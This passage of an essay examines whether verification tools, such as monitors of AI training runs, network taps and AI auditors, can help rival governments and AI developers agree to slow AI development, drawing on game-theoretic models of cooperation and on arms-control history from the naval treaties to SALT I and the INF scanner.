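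Daley thinks monitoring of AI could be useful, but writes that "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any very large training run in advance and let monitors check it. This would prevent surprises without requiring either country to stop. He thinks both might want this if they expected AI development to continue, doubted that a small lead would last, and feared the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. But if a lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome the warning and the country ahead would have strong reason to refuse. Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder through a feedback loop between spying and suspicion.

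The reply to Gray is that countries can be hostile and still want to avoid the same disaster. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made this the basis of arms control in 1961, when they wrote of the common interest "even between potential enemies". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls the idea that hostile states almost always share important military interests the fundamental postulate of arms control. Both sides can lose a war, in the sense that both would have preferred some other outcome, even if only one can win it. He mentions that even in the Second World War the two sides refrained from using poison gas, though he grants that one of them may have miscalculated. Nuclear weapons gave enemies much more to fear in common. Advanced AI could do the same if each government believed that a race might produce a system neither could control.

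Enemies also don't need to want an agreement for the same reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage, without firm consensus on what they were for. Its main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Trachtenberg uses the same treaty as his main example of failure, because American officials expected it to discourage a Soviet build-up of offensive missiles and a huge build-up followed. The two accounts are compatible because the Soviets were willing to sign without adopting American strategic thinking. Trachtenberg sets too high a standard when he asks for shared goals, since two governments only have to prefer the same agreement to having none.

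Arms control made its greatest progress while the Soviet Union was liberalizing under Mikhail Gorbachev, and Jervis concedes to the critics that those internal changes mattered more than technical breakthroughs or clever ideas. If political change was the main cause, better tools might not have achieved much under Gorbachev's predecessors.

Even so, Gray's paradox leaves out the middle cases, in which rivals are hostile enough to need an agreement and frightened enough to accept one. As supporters of the tools say, the difficulty of verification can decide whether these rivals reach an agreement. Engineers can make verification easier, but whether joint restraint has any added value depends on what the governments want and fear.

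### Which tools face which obstacle

Free-riding mainly affects work that everyone can use once it exists, such as a published method for checking training records. A government can copy the method without having helped pay for it. But the work needs only one willing funder, and ARIA has already funded research of this kind, so free-riding will probably delay the research or leave too little of it rather than prevent it entirely.

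The three objections mostly don't apply to negotiation and arbitration software for businesses. Two firms that hire an AI arbitrator keep most of the benefit themselves, and if they are drafting a contract, they both already want a deal. They do have to choose the same system, but if it is cheap, each firm needs only a little confidence in the other to adopt it.

Network taps and a jointly hired AI auditor raise the problem of who goes first. With only two developers, neither can free-ride on installation, because a developer that refuses the taps doesn't get the slowdown. Free-riding becomes possible with ten developers. If eight of them could sustain a slowdown by paying for inspections, each of the ten would like to be one of the two that don't pay.

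Satellites avoid the problem of going first, but they don't give the rival a reason to want limits. Gray's objection therefore applies to them as much as to any other tool for governments that distrust each other.

An international inspectorate for AI training would face all these difficulties. Countries that hadn't paid for it would still benefit from a safer race. The inspectorate would be worth little until the main powers joined. The United States and China would each have to prefer a slowdown to a chance of winning.

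## The view that small or one-sided steps can start the process

The critics' argument shows that some cooperation has to come before the tool, but not how much. People who take the middle position accept that rivals can't get an inspectorate without doing something for it first, but they think this first step can be quite small. A few parties might do the group a minor favour, or one party might install a tool for its own reasons, and the result could support much more cooperation than anyone had to show at the start.

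### Leverage

In Tokugawa-era Japan, villagers shared the forests that gave them firewood and building timber. Every household gained by taking too much, and nobody could watch a whole forest, so villages appointed guards, or "detectives", who caught and fined offenders. The villagers then had to worry that a guard might take bribes or invent offences. But watching one guard was much easier than watching everyone in the woods, and a guard with a bad name could lose his job and standing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *New Study Reveals the Social Leverage Effect*.

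Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, use the guards as an example of how people who can't solve a hard cooperation problem directly may be able to solve an easier one. Solving the easier problem can change the incentives in the hard one.

Their model contains two dilemmas, one inside the other. In each round, a long-lived player may meet a stranger, who decides whether to trust the player. Trust costs the stranger something and benefits the player. A trusted player then either returns the favour, at a cost of *c*₁, or cheats. Players who don't meet a stranger in that round can contribute to an institution, at a cost of *c*₂. The institution uses the contributions to reward players who return favours, fine those who cheat, or watch dealings more closely. Contributors get no direct return. Their only reason to contribute or to return a favour is that the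 next stranger may know about it and trust them.

Contributing is easier to sustain than returning favours when it costs no more and strangers are at least as likely to see it. The institution makes returning favours easier too, so the comparison has to allow for that help:

*c*₂ ≤ *c*₁ − *β* − *γ* and *p*₂ ≥ *p*₁ + *π*₁

Here *β* is the institution's reward for returning a favour and *γ* is its fine for cheating. A stranger sees a player's contribution with probability *p*₂ and sees how the player treated the last stranger with probability *p*₁. The institution's monitoring raises *p*₁ by *π*₁. When both conditions hold, every player patient enough to return favours is also patient enough to contribute.

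Patience matters because a player who returns a favour gives something up now and is rewarded later. In the model, patience ranges from 0 to 1, and a player with a patience of 0.3 values a reward in the next round at 30 per cent of its size. Suppose returning a favour lowers a player's payoff by 0.3, being trusted raises it by 2, players meet strangers half the time and strangers see a quarter of past dealings. Without an institution, a player needs a patience of at least 0.3/(0.25 × 0.5 × 2), or 1.2, to return a favour. Since patience cannot exceed 1, everybody cheats and no stranger trusts anyone.

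Suppose players can now contribute to an institution at a cost of 0.1, and strangers see three quarters of the contributions. The institution produces three units of incentives from every unit it receives and splits them equally between fines and monitoring. If the players' patience scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those above about 0.15 contribute, and those above about 0.30 also return favours. About 70 per cent of players therefore return favours, where nobody did before, although the only new voluntary step was a small, visible payment.

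This works only if the institution is efficient. If it produces only a third of a unit of incentives from each unit it receives, the patience needed to return a favour stays at about 0.97. Strangers who trusted a contributor would then be cheated about 96 times in 100. They would stop trusting contributors, and players would have no reason to contribute.

The idea fits AI companies fairly well in one respect. Funding verification research is cheap and public, while slowing down is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. A company that wants a good reputation with customers, regulators or recruits might fund the research long before it would slow down. The idea fits less well for two governments that worry mainly about each other, because they aren't trying to earn the future trust of many strangers. They might care what their allies think, but that is a weaker incentive than the model assumes.

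The model also requires people who are already inclined to cooperate, which Lie-Panis and colleagues accept and support with evidence. Across 23 societies, better institutions are associated with more honesty when no institution is watching. In Italy, the best predictor of a regional government's performance was how readily people in the region took part in groups such as sports clubs and choral societies. Leverage therefore amplifies an existing willingness to cooperate, and it does not help rivals who have none.

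A more serious objection is that it is unclear how such an arrangement would begin. Lie-Panis and colleagues work out which arrangements would be stable, but leave to further research how people would reach one. It is also stable for strangers to trust nobody, because a good reputation is then worthless, so nobody contributes and strangers have no reason to change their minds. In *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) see a logical puzzle in systems that fine people for not paying towards enforcement. Such a fine makes sense only if people already accept that they ought to pay, but the system is supposed to establish that rule. They conjecture that an early enforcer punishes some outsider whom nobody will defend, and that onlookers then infer he must have broken a rule. Probably nobody would want to found an AI inspectorate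 this way.

The model by Lie-Panis and colleagues solves part of the puzzle because it needs no earlier rule. It is in strangers' own interest to avoid people who don't contribute, since anyone too impatient to contribute will also cheat. But contributing is evidence about a player only once enough players do it. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* partly shows how adoption could spread. In its model, people either judge others for themselves or rely on reputation scores from an institution, and this reliance can spread by social contagion, depending on the institution's size and how much bad behaviour it tolerates. However, the institution already exists when the spread begins.

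### Critical mass

A party may also adopt a tool because it is useful straight away. Internet engineers call a technology "incrementally deployable" if its early adopters benefit, so that it can spread without everyone switching at once. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) defines this as a mathematical relation between states of a system. One state is incrementally deployable against another if the parties who move towards it gain by moving. No other state, even one that everybody would prefer, is incrementally deployable against a Nash equilibrium such as mutual racing. Avramopoulos takes this to mean that a group of rational individuals isn't necessarily rational as a group.

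Many internet technologies need a critical mass of adopters, because the value of adopting rises with the number of adopters and is less than the cost when there are only a few. One example is Secure-BGP, a safer version of the system that routes internet traffic.

Suppose a monitoring tool costs 3 and is worth 1 to a party that adopts it alone, plus 0.5 for each other adopter.

| Others who have already adopted | Value to the next adopter | Value less cost |
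|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The fifth adopter breaks even and everyone after that gains, so the critical mass is five. In general, the critical mass is 1 + (cost − lone-adopter value)/(gain from each other adopter), which here is 1 + (3 − 1)/0.5 = 5.

If twenty parties could use the tool, five of them have to act together, and the other fifteen can follow their own interest. The process therefore needs less cooperation to start than it ends with. Five allies who already trust one another might manage this even if all twenty never could.

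Engineers can lower the threshold to three adopters by cutting the cost to 2. Cutting the cost to 1, or raising the lone-adopter value to 3, removes the threshold, because the first party then has nothing to lose by adopting. Making the tool more valuable when others use it can lower the threshold but not remove it. If each other adopter added 2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to two, but no increase of this kind can bring it to one, because the first adopter has no one else to use the tool with.

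A sponsor, such as a charity, could also cover the early adopters' losses. If each party considers only how many have already joined, subsidies totalling 5 (2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5) would bring in the first four. Once all twenty had joined, each would be 7.5 better off before counting the subsidies, for a combined gain of 150.

Avramopoulos proposes an insurance scheme that may be cheaper still. The insurer offers to cover the cost to any buyer who commits to adopting and then finds too few others doing the same. He analyses this in the stag hunt, or assurance game, and finds that parties may adopt without buying the insurance, because its availability alone removes so much of the risk. But the insurer must be able to hold buyers to their commitment, and buyers must believe the insurer would pay. He writes that if someone set up the scheme and adoption didn't follow, one of his assumptions would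 be wrong, such as the assumption that the parties are rational.

The calculation also assumes that only adopters benefit from other adopters, which is often false. Suppose that outsiders also gain 0.5 each time somebody adopts. The sixth party then gets 2.5 without doing anything and 3.5 − 3, or 0.5, by adopting. It is 2 worse off for joining, as the first party was, and the same is true of every later party, so no number of adopters is a critical mass. A shared database of test results that only members can read could reach critical mass, but a slowdown that makes the whole world safer might never do so, because developers outside it are safer too.

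The number of parties also matters. If the only two parties are rivals, each gets at most 1.5 from the tool, so neither would ever want it at a cost of 3. Having five willing allies doesn't help much if the agreement needs a particular country that isn't among them.

Parties can also install a tool without agreeing to anything. A developer might put monitoring equipment on its own servers to catch thieves, and its rivals might do the same for the same reason. They would then all have the equipment without having promised to slow down. Such a promise would be easier to make, since they would already have paid for much of what it requires. Whether they wanted to make it would still depend on what they hoped to gain from racing.

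### Conditional pledges

A party that fears being alone can make a promise that counts only if others make it too. The economist Alexander Tabarrok explained how this works with a flood. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagined people on a plain who must raise a dike to six feet before the river rises. Anything lower is useless. Each person has these payoffs:

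| | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | −100 | 900 |
| **Doesn't help** | 0 | 950 |

Nobody helps build the dike, and the plain floods. Tabarrok pointed out that people have two reasons for staying at home. Some expect the others not to come and don't want to waste their effort on a dike that won't hold. Others expect the dike to be built without them and would rather not carry earth. Even people who would never knowingly take advantage of their neighbours might stay at home for the first reason.

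The mayor can prevent wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. A volunteer whose neighbours stay away then loses nothing, so the −100 becomes 0. But staying at home while others work is still worth 950, against 900 for helping, so the mayor instead requires everybody to agree to help before work starts. Each person now chooses between a dike that everyone builds, worth 900, and no dike, worth nothing. This arrangement is an assurance contract. Many treaties work similarly, taking effect only when a set number of countries have ratified them.

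If I expect you to refuse an assurance contract, I lose nothing by refusing too, and if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, I am better off refusing. You may reason the same way about me, and then both our expectations are correct. Avramopoulos designed a similar scheme, in which a unanimous vote commits everyone to adopt a technology. He argued that unanimity is the only plausible result, because voting yes never hurts and nobody wants to leave a unanimous vote once it exists. That argument depends on voting taking no effort or money.

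Tabarrok's remedy was to pay people who had agreed to a plan if it failed. Suppose a project needs all five parties to pledge. If it goes ahead, each gains 5 and pays 3. If anyone refuses, the project is cancelled and the organizer pays 1 to each party that pledged.

| | All four others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledges** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| **Refuses** | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is better whatever the others do, so a party doesn't need to trust them or guess what they will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and Tabarrok called his scheme a dominant assurance contract. A party that expects the project to fail still pledges, to collect the 1, so the project goes ahead even if all five parties expect it to fail.

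The organizer collects 15 from the five parties, so if the work costs 12 he keeps 3. If one party refuses, he owes 4 in bonuses. In theory that never happens, but the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* reports that organizers pay the bonuses about a third of the time, so an organizer has to subtract them from his profits.

A sponsor's conditional offer could deal with the problem of who pays for a monitor. Suppose two AI developers each get 1 from racing and would get 3 from restraint, and a monitor costs 3 to develop. Without a sponsor, each waits for the other to pay. The sponsor offers to develop the monitor only if both pay 1.5, and promises 0.2 to a developer that pledges if the other refuses. Each developer then gets 1.5 if both pledge, 1.2 if it pledges alone, and 1 if it refuses, so each does better by pledging whatever the other does.

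The evidence that people respond this way comes mostly from Tabarrok and his collaborators. In *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017), he wrote that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that the contracts increased the supply of public goods, such as dikes, which benefit people whether or not they pay. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he says that the bonuses "work!", based on later laboratory tests he ran with both men. The Foresight Institute's summary adds that the best version paid bonuses only to people who pledged early. Standard assurance contracts, which pay no bonuses, have a poorer record. An abstract listed in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers* says that most crowdfunding campaigns fail and attributes this to the standard contract, under which people wait to see what others do.

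Outside the laboratory, the contracts work somewhat less well when the organizer doesn't know what each party wants. In the example, everybody gains 5. If one of the five secretly expects to win a race and doesn't want the project, requiring all five to pledge gives that party a veto. If the organizer requires only four, a party that expects four others to pledge does better by refusing, since it gets 5 without contributing instead of 2. The project can still go ahead with four pledges, but pledging is no longer best in every case, and each party would prefer to be the one that doesn't pledge. Tabarrok worked out what a profit-seeking organizer would do if he knew only that people's valuations were spread evenly between nothing and some maximum. With a large group, he would require about half of them to pledge, and the project would go ahead only about half the time, even if it cost nothing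 to carry out. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that the contracts can raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the project above some minimum.

A contract between states also needs someone to enforce it. The parties promise to pay if everyone signs, and the organizer promises to pay the bonus if somebody doesn't. A court can hold companies in one country to both promises. In his Cato Unbound essay, Tabarrok allowed that fleets and armies might need different institutions from bridges and harbours.

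Governments can pledge money without a court to enforce the pledges, because each can deposit its share with a bank in a third country and the sponsor can deposit the bonuses there too. Restraint can't be held in escrow, so governments that pledged to slow down would still need a monitor to catch cheats. Conditional pledges can therefore help rivals pay for a monitor, or agree to install one on the same day, but they can't replace it. A bonus of any likely size also wouldn't persuade a government to join if it thinks it is about to win.

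### Imposition by the powerful

The arguments so far assume that parties join because they want to. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), the political scientist Terry Moe objected that political institutions often don't begin this way, and criticized theorists for treating them as voluntary arrangements that make everyone involved better off. That description fits business partners, who can walk away from a bad deal. But when a legislature creates an agency, the losing side has to obey it too, unless its members leave the country, so the winners don't have to offer terms that the losers would accept.

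A government could remove the problem of who goes first by ordering every AI company in its territory to install the same monitoring equipment by the same date. No company would have to guess what its competitors will do, and none could wait for another to pay. Moe adds that agencies are easier to protect than to create. In the United States, opponents need new legislation to abolish an agency, and its supporters have many chances to block the bill, so it can outlast the coalition that set it up.

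Economic historians have argued that the English kings of the seventeenth century benefited from giving up power to parliament and the courts, because lenders could then trust them to repay. The usual interpretation is that both sides agreed to this arrangement because they gained from it. Moe points out that the kings resisted fiercely and that it took violence and revolution to settle the matter. A ruler may therefore resist a commitment even when it would benefit him.

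Power also operates between countries. Moe describes the work of Lloyd Gruber, who noticed that a few large states can create an institution on their own and so change everyone else's choices. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 5 when there is no trade bloc. Once its neighbours form one, it gets 2 by staying out and 3 by joining. It joins and appears willing, though it would rather the bloc had never existed. Gruber argued that this happened to Mexico with the North American Free Trade Agreement, and to Italy and Britain with the European Monetary System. Moe thinks the logic is right but grants that it is hard to calculate what each country would have gained otherwise.

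The same pressure lowers the critical mass of a monitoring tool. Suppose that each adopter of the tool that costs 3 and is worth 1 alone also makes outsiders 0.5 worse off, perhaps by refusing to trade with them. A third party facing two adopters then gets 2 − 3 = −1 by adopting and −1 by staying out. It loses nothing by joining, so the critical mass falls from five to three.

But the method works for bad tools as well. Suppose other adopters add nothing to the tool's value, so that everybody who adopts it ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had. With the same penalty, a party facing four adopters gets −2 whether or not it adopts, and a party facing five does better by adopting. Twenty parties could all end up using a tool that none of them would have chosen. The spread of a tool under pressure is therefore poor evidence that the members benefit.

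Supporters of easier bargaining might reply that the winners could compensate the losers. If the institution increases the total gain, there is enough to pay everyone. Moe answers that such bargains are usually impractical in politics, because it is hard to identify everyone affected and to make promises that will survive the next election. Better negotiation tools might reduce these difficulties. But winners who don't need the losers' consent have no reason to pay them, even if compensation is easy to arrange.

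Imposition also requires prior cooperation. Moe stresses that the winners must cooperate among themselves before they can impose anything on the rest. Legislators and lobbies must put together a majority, and countries that want to impose sanctions must agree to bear the cost. He adds that the prospect of governing the others gives the winners a reason to overcome their own differences. As with a critical mass, the starting group is smaller, and may be easier to assemble, than one that must include everyone.

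The group that starts the process may still be the wrong one. The United States can impose rules on American companies and China on Chinese ones, and either might press smaller countries to join its scheme. But neither can simply impose a scheme on the other, and two such schemes could leave the governments racing as before, though with better control over their own companies.

An imposed monitor also has to get its information from people who didn't want to be monitored. Moe cites the political scientist Margaret Levi, who found that even predatory rulers collect revenue most efficiently when their subjects comply half willingly, and that rulers may have to adopt institutions the public considers legitimate to win that compliance. Inspectors of AI training would depend on goodwill even more than tax collectors do, because they would rely on records written by the developer, even one that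 resented them.

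## How far monitoring can go without the other side's consent

A government doesn't need its rival's permission to photograph the rival's missile bases from space. If each can see enough from outside, the two can agree on limits without letting in inspectors or installing anything first. Rival governments have been trying to limit arms this way since the 1920s, so arms control offers the longest record for judging how far such monitoring can go.

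Two governments in an arms race could keep the same balance of power for less money if both built fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments rarely agree to do so because inspectors would also learn things that are useful in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the usual explanation, that each government fears the other would cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could open its bases and factories until its rival was satisfied. Under Gray's paradox, hostility itself prevents agreement, but in Coe and Vaynman's model even bitter enemies can reach a deal if the monitoring tells the watcher enough without endangering the watched country.

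### Deals without inspectors

In each round of the model, two countries, A and B, divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. A either offers B a share, attacks, or starts arming. B can secretly try to build new weapons that would improve its bargaining position. Under an arms control deal, A makes more generous offers as long as B doesn't arm, and stops making them if it catches B trying.

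In a "closed deal", A relies on unilateral monitoring, such as spies and satellites. In an "open deal", B also helps by admitting inspectors or handing over information, which is cooperative monitoring. A closed deal can hold if, and only if,

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | What a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now | 0.9 |
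| *λ* | Chance that one round of secret work gives B the new weapons | 0.2 |
| *k* | What that work costs B | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects unfinished work without B's help | To be found |
| *S* | What the two countries together gain from the deal, compared with having none | 1 |
| *W* | What B can expect once it has the new weapons | |
| *V* | What B gets if the deal collapses | |
| *W* − *V* | The prize for cheating | 2.5 or 5 |

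The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, the prize adjusted for the chance of winning it and the wait, minus the cost of the work. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. *S* is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses it if the work succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if the work fails and A detects it.

With a prize of 2.5, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.35. The left-hand side is 0.18 + 0.72*τ*, so *τ* must be at least 0.17/0.72, which means A has to catch about 24 per cent of unfinished attempts. With a prize of 5, the temptation is 0.8 and A has to catch about 86 per cent. The table also covers the case where the weapons take longer to build, so that each round of work has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding.

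| Prize for cheating | Detection needed if *λ* is 0.2 | Detection needed if *λ* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | None |
| 2.5 | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 21% |
| 5 | 86% | 32% |
| 6 | No level is enough | 43% |

Weapons that take a long time to build are much easier to limit, because a cheater has to avoid detection for longer. Negotiators can also reduce the gain from cheating by choosing a different limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when nobody else is supposed to have any.

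In the bottom row, even certain detection fails when *λ* is 0.2, because B has a one-in-five chance of finishing before A can respond. Coe and Vaynman's argument assumes that rounds are short enough to prevent this. Daley similarly argues that a monitor gives no warning if it reports a forbidden AI training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### Deals with inspectors

If unilateral monitoring catches too little, B can make up the difference by letting A see more. The condition for a closed deal then applies with the higher rate of detection, but the deal also has to be safe for B. A might use what its inspectors learn to attack B or to arm more effectively against it. Let *X* be what A can expect from such a conflict while B is open to inspection. The security condition is

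1 + *δX* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The left-hand side is the sum of what A could get by exploiting B's openness and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. (The 1 is the value of the current round, which passes before either can act.) The right-hand side is the value of everything the two countries have to divide. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will keep both countries in the deal.

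Suppose the two countries are dividing something worth 1 per round, which comes to 10 in total when *δ* is 0.9. If the deal collapses, A gets 6 and B gets 3, and the remaining 1 is lost to weapons or war. B would get 8 if it armed successfully. The prize is then 5 and the surplus is 1, so A needs to catch at least 86 per cent of cheating. The security condition becomes 4.5 + 0.9*X* ≤ 10, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict only from 6 to about 6.11 before the deal becomes unsafe.

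Now suppose A's spies and satellites catch half of all cheating. A needs to catch at least 86 per cent, so inspections must add at least 36 percentage points. If every ten points of detection improve A's prospects in a conflict by 0.02, the inspections improve them by about 0.07, and a deal is possible. If every ten points improve them by 0.05, B can't safely let A catch more than about 72 per cent, so no level of openness suits both countries.

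The problem for B is that A can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave A no military advantage, some level of openness would always support a deal, even if the banned weapon were decisive. With near-perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off when B cheated than if they had never made a deal. This result, like the rest of the model, assumes that A would detect cheating quickly.

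### Iraq and the naval treaties

Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War, and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The United States therefore had good reason to doubt that its own spies would be enough to monitor Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Thorough inspections could have confirmed the suspension.

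But Washington was also trying to get Saddam overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors most needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. These were the visits Iraq usually obstructed. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

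In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, which supports Coe and Vaynman's account. Their further claim, that there would have been no war without the trade-off, is harder to show. They note that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found out the truth at modest cost. But Saddam's government had already fallen, so we can't infer from the search whether any inspections he could have survived would have satisfied Washington.

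The Iraq case also raises doubts about proposals to solve the problem with a neutral monitor, such as a jointly hired AI auditor, because the inspectors there worked for the United Nations. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle report only on compliance, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it.

The great powers had been better able to monitor each other's warships. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large ships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another". Spies couldn't tell whether a ship was slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty didn't think small excesses mattered.

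The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed to none. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked both, as Allied supervisors had done in defeated Germany, and even the French admitted that the German system had worked. But Britain didn't want anyone to see how few supplies it had. It had promised to protect France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show that the promise was worthless. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

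The naval case is some of the best evidence for the model. The same governments were discussing ships and aeroplanes in the same years, so hostility among them can't explain why they limited ships but not aeroplanes. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* finds little sign in the records of another possible explanation, that governments wanted to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, since each government tended to claim that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

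The naval treaties restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home. Good monitoring had helped the powers reach an agreement but couldn't make them want to keep it.

### Satellites and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately had doubts about inspections too, according to the appendix, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. Eight years later, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two sides agreed to limits without any inspections.

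Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. American analysts could now count Soviet missile silos in photographs, so American negotiators stopped insisting on inspections. The photographs didn't reveal how many missiles the Soviets had, so the agreement limited launchers, meaning silos and the tubes on submarines. For five years, it froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,620 for the Soviet Union.

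The United States and the Soviet Union built reconnaissance satellites to learn what weapons the other had and where they were, not for arms control. The United States was already photographing Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s. Satellites have high lone-adopter value, since a government gains by having them whether or not its rival signs an agreement. By the time of SALT I, both governments had built satellites that could check compliance with it, without having to wait for each other.

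The satellites also can't be the whole explanation, because American ones were already in orbit when the freeze proposal failed. Satellites had improved by 1972, but the Soviet Union had also begun putting its missiles in underground silos. These looked different from the open pads it used for space rockets, so analysts could more easily tell missile sites from space launch sites. The freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, and by 1972 it had caught up.

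Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, attributes SALT I to politics. The Soviet Union was expanding its missile force quickly, and American officials feared that Europeans would stop believing in American protection. President Nixon wanted a missile defence system to bargain with, but the Vietnam War had turned many senators against such spending, and the Senate approved the money by a single vote in August 1969. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress in Vietnam or with China, so the White House sped up the arms talks to show that his foreign policy was achieving something. He signed the agreements in May 1972 despite private doubts, because he couldn't expect Congress to pay for many new weapons.

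The two accounts are compatible. Politics explains why both governments wanted a deal by 1972, and satellites help explain why they could reach one without inspections and why it covered launchers. Satellites were probably necessary for SALT I but not sufficient.

SALT I also left a lot out. One missile could now carry several independently aimed warheads, and the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads by the time the limits on offensive weapons expired in 1977. Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had neglected such things as accuracy and the number of warheads per target. Cameron attributes the omission to American presidents wanting technical improvements to reassure allies and critics at home, so poor monitoring wasn't the only reason for it. Still, limits on weapons that show up in photographs can move competition towards features that are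 not visible in them.

### The missile factory

Satellites weren't enough to check the ban on intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers negotiated in the 1980s, because the launchers were small and mobile and could move at night. In the first round of talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials believed that the inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons. American officials came to have the same worry about their own factories. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a plant that made breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections altogether.

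One Soviet factory was especially hard to monitor because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had the same first stage. An inspector who opened every canister to tell them apart would have learned a lot about a legal Soviet weapon. In late 1983, after the first round of talks had broken off, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. American engineers eventually produced a scanner that used a kind of X-ray to measure a missile's second stage inside its canister as the missile left the factory. The scan showed whether the missile was an SS-20 and revealed very little else.

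The 1987 treaty let each side watch the gates of one factory and carry out several other kinds of inspection. The Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but thought the monitoring was good enough.

The scanner is the best historical support for developing tools before there is an agreement. The Americans began work on it without Soviet permission while the talks were suspended, and it gave negotiators a safer proposal to make. Installing it at the factory still required Soviet consent. Suspicion continued after that, and Soviet officials later complained that the scanner recorded images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

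Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections in general. In August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions there were. The politicians outvoted him. Many of them had concluded that the army objected more to hide its own incompetence than to protect the country. A scanner doesn't explain why, during the second round of INF talks, Soviet negotiators offered inspectors access to the inside of missile factories when the Americans had asked only to watch the gates.

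Coe and Vaynman regard this as a new Soviet judgment that the trade-off was mild. That is reasonable but incomplete, because leaders who have decided to improve relations may also worry less about what inspectors could learn. If so, the milder trade-off is partly a result of the political change, and we can't tell from the INF case how much the engineering achieved by itself.

Negotiating positions are also unreliable evidence. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have refused on its own territory, confident that the Soviets would refuse first and look bad.

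### Scientists who started before the governments agreed

The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which made them a natural subject for early technical work. An international Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976 to design and test a worldwide system for detecting them. Daley credits the group with two decades of work on ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That system's sensors around the world pick up vibrations in the ground, sounds in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. The system can therefore gather most of the information needed about a suspected test from outside the country concerned.

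Because of the group's work, negotiators in the 1990s didn't have to invent a monitoring system from nothing. But the work couldn't make governments want a ban, and the treaty came only after the Cold War had ended. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it haven't done so. As Daley notes, the group also worked within an established system of disarmament talks, so it isn't an example of rivals who had no cooperation to build on.

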